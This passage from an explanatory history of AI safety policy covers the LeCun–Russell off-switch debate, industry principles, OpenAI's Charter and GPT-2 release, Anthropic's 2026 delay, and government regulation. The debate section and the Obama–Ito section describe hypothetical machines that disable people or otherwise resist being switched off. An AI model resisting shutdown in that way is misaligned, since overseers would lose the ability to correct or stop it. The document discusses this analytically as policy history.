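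LeCun replied that this was like warning that cars without brakes would kill people. Nobody competent would leave the brakes out. If the designers subtract a penalty c for disabling a person, the robot presses the button only when

1 − c > 1 − p, so p > c,

and with a penalty of 1 or more it never does. He had other defences too. Designers could add new terms to the objective when they saw bad behaviour, and a second machine built solely to stop the first would win, because specialised machines beat general ones.

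The penalty works because the designers thought of that particular harm. Another participant objected that there are too many possible harms to list, and Russell gave an example from Facebook, LeCun's own company. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, to show that people can quickly correct a bad objective. Russell took this as evidence that capable people had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. Both were right about Facebook, which could change its software whenever it chose. They disagreed about whether people could still correct a machine clever enough to stop them.

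Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who moderated the exchange, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. LeCun also said the debate was premature because nobody yet had even the beginnings of a design for an intelligent autonomous machine.

### Research and principles

Other companies, and sometimes the same ones, took the warnings more seriously. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, co-founder Demis Hassabis made an AI ethics board a condition of the sale, according to Splinter's article. DeepMind and OpenAI also hired safety researchers, though only a handful at first. In 2017 the two teams jointly showed that a program could learn a task from people's judgments about which of two attempts looked better. OpenAI later used a version of this method to train ChatGPT. However, a company with a safety team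 can still release a product before the team has finished its work.

The Partnership on AI, which Amazon, DeepMind, Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft announced in September 2016, asked little of its members. *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (Suleyman, 2016) described it as a forum for open discussion that would also formulate best practices. Under its *Tenets*, members "endeavor to uphold" eight principles, one of which includes ensuring that AI is "robust, reliable, trustworthy". The tenets set no test that a product must pass before release and no penalty for members that ignore them.

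Google's AI Principles of June 2018 were more specific, at least about weapons. Thousands of Google employees had signed a petition against Project Maven, in which the company's AI analysed drone footage for the American military, and dozens had resigned (Kelleher 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*). Google then ruled out four kinds of AI:

- technology likely to cause overall harm
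- weapons whose main purpose is to injure people
- surveillance that violates international norms
- anything whose purpose contravenes international law or human rights

On safety, Google promised to follow best practices and to test its systems in constrained environments "in appropriate cases". If there was a material risk of harm, it would proceed only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Google therefore had to weigh the risks before deployment, but it decided for itself which cases needed a test and how much risk was too much. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the principles "concrete standards", but CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted that he did not specify how anyone would hold the company to them. The vows on weapons and surveillance were the firmest part of the document, but Google dropped them in February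 2025, less than seven years after making them, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025).

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that the last stage of AGI development might become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

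The trigger is a statement about a timeline. If F is the year in which the rival builds AGI and t is the present year, the condition is

P(F ≤ t + 2) > 0.5.

OpenAI would therefore start helping a rival about two years before the date by which that rival was as likely as not to have built AGI. Half the staff who voted on the question around 2020 thought AGI was likely by 2035. If they had thought one particular rival was likely to build it by then, and had never changed their minds, the promise would have taken effect only in about 2033 and would not have limited how hard OpenAI competed before that.

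In the race model, the promise amounted to low enmity towards a careful rival, which makes a race safer if rivals believe the promise. Rivals had reasons to doubt it. OpenAI would have to estimate the progress of a competitor that was probably keeping its work secret, then decide whether that competitor's values and precautions were good enough. OpenAI's founders had started the laboratory because they distrusted others with AGI, so they might not find many rivals that qualified. If OpenAI thought it was equally close to AGI, it could also say that the rival was not ahead. The two-year trigger was only an example, and the Charter named nobody outside the company to decide when the promise applied.

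OpenAI would also have had to keep the promise when doing so was most expensive. Its Charter said that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Karen Hao, whose 2020 article drew on nearly three dozen interviews, reported that OpenAI's leaders had realised in 2017 that they needed far more money to keep up with the growth in computing. In 2019 they set up a for-profit arm in which the first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. OpenAI required investors to accept that the Charter came before their returns. Hao nevertheless concluded that competitiveness and the pressure to raise money had eroded the company's founding ideals of openness and collaboration.

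### The staged release of GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could continue a piece of writing coherently for a page or more, but withheld the full model. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use the model to produce misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate abuse, spam and phishing. It released a version less than a tenth of the size, without the training code or data.

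OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew other researchers could reproduce the model, and mainly hoped to give people time to discuss what such systems would do. In May it adopted a plan of *staged release*, in which it would publish successively larger versions and study the effects of each. It also gave selected partners early access to the largest ones.

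| Release in 2019 | Parameters (adjustable numbers) | Share of the full model | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | Not given |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| 5 November | 1,558 million | 100% | 6.91 |

The credibility scores come from a survey by Cornell researchers. In an earlier Cornell experiment, 72 percent of one group of readers had found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83 percent for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had chosen the GPT-2 samples, so the figure shows what a propagandist could achieve with some effort. OpenAI said in August that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models. By November it was more willing to release the full model, because the text was only slightly more convincing than that of the half-size version. Comparing each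 model only with the previous one is a weak safeguard if a company does it repeatedly, because small increases can add up to a large one.

OpenAI's partners at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. Such text was hard to detect. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's output, but the company thought a usable detector would need at least 99.9 percent accuracy. To see why, suppose that 100 of 10,000 articles are machine-written and that a detector classifies 95 percent of each kind correctly. It flags 95 of the machine-written articles but also 495 written by people, so about five of every six flags are wrong. At 99.9 percent accuracy, it would wrongly flag only about ten articles.

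OpenAI delayed GPT-2's release by almost nine months, then released it without a reliable way to detect its output. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it admitted that it could not know of every threat. There was also much less reason to wait, because more than five groups had told OpenAI by August that they had replicated GPT-2, and others had released larger models by November.

Many researchers thought the caution was excessive or insincere. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* describes a flurry of press coverage about AI research that was "too dangerous to release". EFF, an American digital rights group, criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up. Others accused the company of seeking publicity, a charge that a former OpenAI intern took up in KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019). MIT Technology Review pointed out that OpenAI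 changed its plan to a staged release in May, after its original announcement.

The announcement brought OpenAI attention, but according to Hao, employees insisted that they had agreed on the experiment after long internal debate. They accepted that it might have been slight overkill, but thought it would set a precedent for handling more dangerous research. The Allen Institute for AI and the company Hugging Face immediately followed this precedent by taking similar approaches to their own models. A publicity stunt would not have needed nine months of work with outside researchers, though publicity could still have been one of the motives.

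### Paying customers and GPT-3

GPT-3 was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, and OpenAI never published the model itself. From June 2020, people could apply to use it, and those OpenAI accepted sent text to the company's computers and received a reply. This arrangement let OpenAI cut off anyone who used the model for harassment or spam, which it could not have done if people had their own copies.

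This arrangement also let OpenAI charge for each use. The company said it wanted the revenue to pay for research, and in September 2020 it sold Microsoft an exclusive licence to the underlying model. Controlling access to GPT-3 was good for both safety and business, unlike holding back GPT-2, which had brought in no direct income. The GPT-3 decision is therefore poor evidence of how OpenAI would act when the two conflicted. OpenAI dropped the waiting list in November 2021, when it judged its safeguards good enough, and opened ChatGPT to the public a year later.

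### The Charter's successor

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published a new statement, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). Its five principles are democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. They do not include the Charter's promise to stop competing and assist a rival. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, and Altman did not say whether the new principles replaced it.

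The nearest equivalent to the old promise is Altman's expectation that OpenAI would at times have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This covers more situations than the old promise, since it does not require a rival to be ahead. But it sets no condition for when this would happen, and Altman did not say who would decide that a problem was serious or that the companies had solved it. He did promise that OpenAI would be transparent about when and why its principles changed.

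Altman later called the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced", but credited it with leading OpenAI to *iterative deployment*, which means releasing successive systems and learning from how people use them. This approach assumes that developers can learn some of what they need to make a system safe only after deploying it. That is reasonable for problems like spam, but not for irreversible failures.

### Six weeks at Anthropic

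Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had helped write both *Concrete Problems* and the GPT-2 announcement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how he thinks one company can make the others safer. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such conversations, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". If he is right, precautions can help a company compete for staff, which the race model leaves out. But his evidence is his own experience, and he acknowledges that leading the field also speeds it up. OpenAI had accepted the same trade-off in 2018, when it said it had to be at the cutting edge.

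In the same essay, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, because it had decided that its security and alignment were not yet good enough for the next generation. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, no incident had prompted the decision, and Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. Less than two weeks earlier, the company had sold shares to the public for the first time.

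The delay was much shorter than GPT-2's, but it came before training, whereas OpenAI had withheld a model that already existed. Waiting before training gives a company time to improve its defences before there is a model to steal or lose control of.

Outsiders could not easily tell how much Anthropic had given up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a LessWrong post, asked whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the pause were fake, someone inside the company would probably expose it.

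Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, expected the six-week wait to delay dangerous AI by only two to three days, or about 6 percent of the six weeks. Lifland (2026) gives this median estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* and adds that the true figure is probably slightly higher. The effect is so small because Anthropic's research continues during the wait, so training that starts in January can use any better methods the researchers have found since November.

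Both descriptions can be right, because six extra weeks may matter a good deal for the security of one model even if they barely change when AI becomes dangerous.

Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research to make later models more capable. Lifland's group expected this to have a larger effect. If Anthropic kept to the wait throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development, the group expected full automation of AI research to come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. Amodei wanted a law requiring every company to wait 60 to 90 days, which the group estimated would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. But the group thought making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over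 China, and so would probably require an agreement between the two countries.

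## How governments responded to the warnings

A company that delays a product on its own may fall behind its rivals, but a government can require every company to wait. When the White House consulted the public about AI in 2016, hardly anyone asked for that. Even the people most worried about superintelligence advised against broad regulation.

### What people told the White House

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president, announced its work on AI on 3 May 2016. It then helped run five workshops, which more than 2,000 people attended. Dario Amodei spoke about the problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* at the Pittsburgh workshop on safety and control. The office also asked for written comments by 22 July and received 161 from individuals, academics, non-profits and companies, according to the White House (2016).

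The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reproduces the comments it received unedited. One person wrote only "Use Clarke's three laws!", presumably meaning Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. A truck driver warned that automating one of the country's most common jobs would cause mass unemployment.

Nick Bostrom wrote that human-level AI might be possible "in the decades to come" and that accidents with sufficiently advanced systems could seriously endanger society. But he called regulation on these grounds "extremely premature and undesirable", because existing systems were far too weak to be dangerous on that scale. He wanted the government to fund safety research and keep in touch with groups studying long-term risks. He suggested four topics researchers could start on at once: overseeing a system when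 feedback is scarce, stopping it from resisting interruption, preventing reward hacking, and inferring what people value from their behaviour.

MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* includes similar advice from its director, Nate Soares, who recommended against broad regulation because experts were uncertain about the future and AI might save lives in the meantime. In the long run, he wanted policymakers to reward developers for working together so that they would not race. His colleague Andrew Critch worried about machine learning researchers' habit of building something to see what happens, which is often quicker than working out the result in advance. He thought nobody should approach a superintelligent machine that way.

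The professional societies thought the danger was remote. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the largest society of AI researchers, wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical of Bostrom's superintelligence and that "false perceptions of threat" should not hold back research. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) thought such systems were decades away and might never exist. It feared that exaggerated hopes would also do harm, by leading people to use AI carelessly and then turn against it when it failed.

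The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, went further and dismissed fears of "rogue AI" as resting on the mistaken idea that machines could become conscious. But the machine Soares worried about in his submission need not be conscious. It would pursue its programmed goal all too well when that goal differed from what people meant.

The two sides disagreed less about the law than about superintelligence, and AAAI was more willing to support legislation than Bostrom was. AAAI called safety research urgent, wanted legislatures to pass "reasonable statutes" for particular uses of AI, and suggested that the government consider limiting how fast and how widely machines make decisions in some settings. The Chamber thought existing laws were enough, but it also supported safety research. Engine, a group that speaks for startups, argued that restricting deployment could delay safety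 work, since many systems improve through use.

Few people in the industry wanted rules either. In *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage and Bryson (2016) quote DeepMind's Demis Hassabis as saying it was "much too early to think about regulation". Brundage and Bryson disagreed, because AI already affected billions of people through search engines and maps, and because policy includes much more than restrictions. Governments were already shaping AI through research grants, patents, liability law and visas for engineers. They also argued that policy can matter most while a technology is young, so governments would lose some of their influence by waiting for AI to mature.

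### Little impact on current policy

The National Science and Technology Council published its conclusions on 12 October 2016. The covering letter called it "very unlikely" that machines would match people's broad intelligence within 20 years. The council agreed with what it saw as the consensus among industry experts that general AI was at least decades away.

The council itself cited less reassuring evidence from Müller and Bostrom's survey, in which half the respondents gave at least even odds of human-level AI by 2040, four years after the end of the period in the letter. If "very unlikely" means a chance of 10 percent or less, someone who accepted both statements would have to assign at least a 40 percent chance to human-level AI arriving in those four years. The survey's median date for a 10 percent chance was 2022.

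The two forecasts conflict partly because the survey used a less demanding definition than the council did. The council also warned that the survey's predictions were highly uncertain, and cited a review in which technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. That finding is an equally good reason to doubt the council's own forecast of "very unlikely".

The council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy", because the right policies for the near and medium term were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears were justified. It thought the best preparation was to deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems while funding research on more capable systems and how to manage them.

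This kind of argument is attractive because, if one policy is best in both cases, nobody has to work out which case is real. That is true of some of the council's recommendations. Agencies need technical experts to regulate cars and drones, and would need them even more if AI became dangerous. Following progress in other countries and teaching engineers about safety are also sensible in either case.

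The government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015 and an estimated $1.2 billion in 2016, and the council wanted a steady increase. It quoted the president's chief economist, Jason Furman, who said his biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it. Faster progress is welcome if the fears about AI are unjustified, but otherwise it lengthens the safety lag unless safety research speeds up as much. The federal budget for AI research in 2016 was about 180 times Farquhar's estimate of that year's spending on existential risk from AI, and a government that took the fears seriously would have wanted to change that ratio.

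How far to change it depends on the probability that the fears are justified, p. Take an invented safety programme that costs $100 million and, if the fears are justified, lowers the chance of a catastrophe by one in a thousand. If avoiding the catastrophe is worth $100 trillion, the programme is worth funding when

p × 0.001 × $100 trillion > $100 million, so p > 0.1 percent.

A government that puts p at 5 percent should pay for this programme and for much less effective ones, while one that is certain p is zero should pay for none of them. The council's companion plan for federal research included long-term safety and alignment but set no budget for them.

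The argument also works badly for anything that takes years to prepare. If a government waits until the fears look justified before writing a law, the law won't be ready until several years later.

The council did, though, do what Bostrom and Soares had asked on regulation. MIRI called the result "very promising" and the council's recommendations on general AI reasonable. The council also took the technical warnings seriously enough to reprint the five problems from *Concrete Problems*.

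The council's strongest statement was that a system "cannot and should not be deployed" if practitioners cannot reach "justified confidence" that it is safe and controllable. Taken literally, this would require safety work to be ready before any release, but the council left developers to judge their own confidence and proposed no penalty for deploying without it. It asked federal agencies to take "extra care" when using AI for important decisions about individuals, and encouraged AI and safety professionals to build a proper engineering discipline together.

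### Signs that general AI was near

The council wanted advance warning if its timeline proved wrong, so officials asked researchers how to recognise that general AI was approaching. The researchers gave three kinds of answer.

| Sign | Example | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| One system handles broad, loosely defined tasks | A robot that does all routine housecleaning as well as a person | Office work came first, and the robot has proved much harder |
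| One method replaces many | A single technique for problems that used to need several | The transformer now handles text, images and speech |
| Learning transfers to new tasks | A model trained on English and Spanish quickly learns to translate Chinese into French or write Russian poetry | GPT-3 could attempt many new tasks after a few examples in 2020 |

The last two signs had largely appeared within about five years. The council had recommended that one of its subcommittees follow such milestones and report on them regularly to senior officials, but it had not proposed any government action once a milestone was passed. President Obama left office 100 days after the letter. Some of the work continued under the next administration, which asked for public comments in September 2018 to update the 2016 research plan, according to NITRD, the office that coordinates federal computing research.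 The updated plan kept safety as one of its priorities.

The council also foresaw that competition might make laboratories more secretive and their progress harder to follow. OpenAI left the model's size and training compute out of its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, citing competition as one reason.

Obama gave his own view in an interview with *Wired*, which MIT News dates to the same day as the council's letter. He thought it prudent to look for benchmarks that would show general intelligence "developing on the horizon". If it took three or five decades to arrive, he said, later generations could "see it coming and figure it out". In an extract published by the Future of Humanity Institute, he said he had directed his national security team to worry less, for now, about machines taking over than about hostile people using AI to break into computer systems.

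Joi Ito, who ran the MIT Media Lab and was interviewing Obama, said a few people saw a fairly high chance of general AI within ten years. He thought it would take a dozen or two breakthroughs, and that people could watch for them. Obama joked that somebody should stay close to the power cord.

A machine is harder to switch off if it has a reason to prevent this, so Bostrom had asked the White House to fund research on interrupting such machines. Obama was also waiting for a sign, which he assumed would come decades in advance. The ten years Ito had mentioned ended in October 2026, when people still disagreed about whether general AI had arrived.

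### Fifty to a hundred years

In March 2017 Steven Mnuchin, the new Treasury secretary, gave a far longer timeline. When a journalist asked him about AI taking over American jobs, he said this was 50 to 100 years away and "not even on my radar screen", according to a transcript in Gizmodo. Axios' *Mnuchin* (2017) adds that he was "not worried at all" about robots displacing people in the near future and was optimistic.

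Mnuchin's critics could cite new estimates of job losses from automation. Fortune (2017) reported that the accounting firm PwC had estimated, the same day as his remarks, that 38 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation by 2030. It also described a study that found each additional industrial robot between 1990 and 2007 had eliminated 6.2 jobs. AIER, an American economic research institute, defended Mnuchin, pointing out that he was answering a question about AI specifically and had separately discussed machines replacing low-paid workers.

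Mnuchin's range, from 2067 to 2117, would have been an unremarkable forecast of when AI could do every job, since the researchers surveyed in 2016 expected that even later. But AI can take over some jobs long before it can do them all, as Waymo's taxis have since shown.

Five months before Mnuchin spoke, the National Science and Technology Council expected automation to be AI's main economic effect in the short term. It also asked for a further study of jobs, which the White House published that December. The government's public estimate then moved by decades because the election had brought in a new administration.

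### Britain, China and Europe

Other governments and parliaments studied the same questions. The science committee of Britain's House of Commons published *Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* on the same day as the White House report, and a House of Lords committee published *AI in the UK: Ready, Willing and Able?* in April 2018. China's State Council issued its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* in July 2017. An expert group appointed by the European Commission published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. In November 2020 the White House budget office issued *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* to federal agencies.

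| Document | Timeline for general AI | Condition for deployment |
|---|---|---|
| White House, 2016 | "Very unlikely" by 2036 | Developers' own confidence that the system is safe |
| House of Commons, 2016 | No date of its own | None yet, but scrutiny should begin |
| China, 2017 | No date, but China should lead the world in AI by 2030 | Laws and the means to assess and control AI's safety by 2025 |
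| House of Lords, 2018 | No date of its own | A full explanation of any decision with a substantial effect on a person's life |
| European expert group, 2019 | No date, and members disagreed about long-term risks | Seven voluntary requirements, with a checklist |
| White House, 2020 | General AI excluded | None in general, with agencies deciding case by case |

The Commons committee thought it was too soon for rules covering the whole field, but wanted careful study of the ethical and legal questions to begin immediately. It proposed a standing commission on AI at the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science. The government never created one, and in late 2017 it instead announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which could advise ministers but had no power over companies.

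The Lords also opposed a general AI law, but they proposed the strictest condition for deployment of the period. They considered it unacceptable to deploy a system with a substantial effect on someone's life unless it could fully explain its decisions. They accepted that this might delay the use of neural networks for some purposes until researchers found a way to explain their decisions.

The government declined to go so far in its reply that June, saying that too much emphasis on transparency could discourage the use of AI, that transparency was sometimes prohibitively difficult for deep learning, and that ministers had to weigh it against AI's benefits. It was right about the difficulty, as researchers still cannot fully explain what a large neural network does. A strict version of the Lords' rule would therefore have kept such systems out of consequential decisions to this day, including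 some in medicine where they may do better than people.

In its draft of December 2018, the European group listed artificial consciousness and self-improving general AI among its critical concerns, but placed them in the very distant future and acknowledged that its members had not agreed on how serious the listed concerns were. In the final version, the group mentioned these examples only in a footnote, where it added that many people thought them unrealistic. In the main text, it still advised keeping long-term concerns in mind, because unlikely events can have very large effects.

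In *Ethics Washing Made in Europe*, a newspaper article of April 2019, Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, described what else had been removed from the guidelines. He had helped to draft a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, including AI that people could no longer understand or control. According to Metzinger, industry members objected, the chairman asked him to take out the phrase "non-negotiable", and the final guidelines had no red lines. He was a party to the dispute, but the language of the final version is softer than that of the published draft.

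China's State Council was unusual in setting dates for safety readiness as well as for progress. It wanted the first ethical norms and regulations in some areas by 2020, and a first set of AI laws and the ability to assess and control AI's safety by 2025. These targets were secondary to industrial ones, such as a core AI industry worth a trillion yuan a year by 2030, but their dates at least made it possible to check whether the government was behind schedule.

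The American guidance of 2020 went furthest in the other direction. The budget office told agencies to avoid any action that "needlessly" hampered innovation and not to hold AI to an impossibly high standard. It limited the guidance to "narrow" AI and explicitly left out systems able to match people across many fields. When the guidance was issued, outside developers had been using GPT-3 for five months. GPT-3 could already write, translate and program, though badly by later standards, and guidance organised around separate applications was of little use for a single model that did all three.

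### When the duties became binding

The first binding duties that applied to the most capable general-purpose models came after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. The table shows the number of years to each duty from the council's letter of 12 October 2016 and from ChatGPT's release.

| Rule | In force | Years after the 2016 report | Years after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's measures on generative AI | 15 August 2023 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
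| President Biden's executive order | 30 October 2023 | 7.0 | 0.9 |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 8.8 | 2.7 |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 9.2 | 3.1 |
| EU AI Act, the Commission's powers to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | 9.8 | 3.7 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 10.2 | 4.1 |

China met its 2025 target early, although its measures deal largely with content the state forbids. President Biden's order required companies to tell the government about their largest training runs and share safety test results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, less than 15 months after it was issued. The laws that remain in Europe and the United States came about nine to ten years after the 2016 report.

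For most of that time, there was nothing for such laws to cover. The EU's strictest duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's law applies to those above 10²⁶. GPT-3's training used about a thirtieth of the European threshold. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was probably the first model above it, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by Epoch AI's estimate. The European duties began about 2.4 years after GPT-4's release, with enforcement powers following a year later.

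An earlier start might have shortened this second delay. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. Member states began adding some before ChatGPT appeared, but most of the negotiation over the strongest models happened afterwards, when hundreds of millions of people were already using them.

The laws mainly require developers to assess and disclose risks. In Europe, developers of the largest models must test them, reduce any serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can restrict a model's sale and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days, and New York will require them to report within 72 hours.

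In practice, China requires companies to pass a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public. Neither the EU nor the two American states require developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing models. California's legislature came closer in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have banned the release of a model posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. This was similar to the council's 2016 position that an unsafe system should not be deployed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and signed the milder SB 53 a year later.
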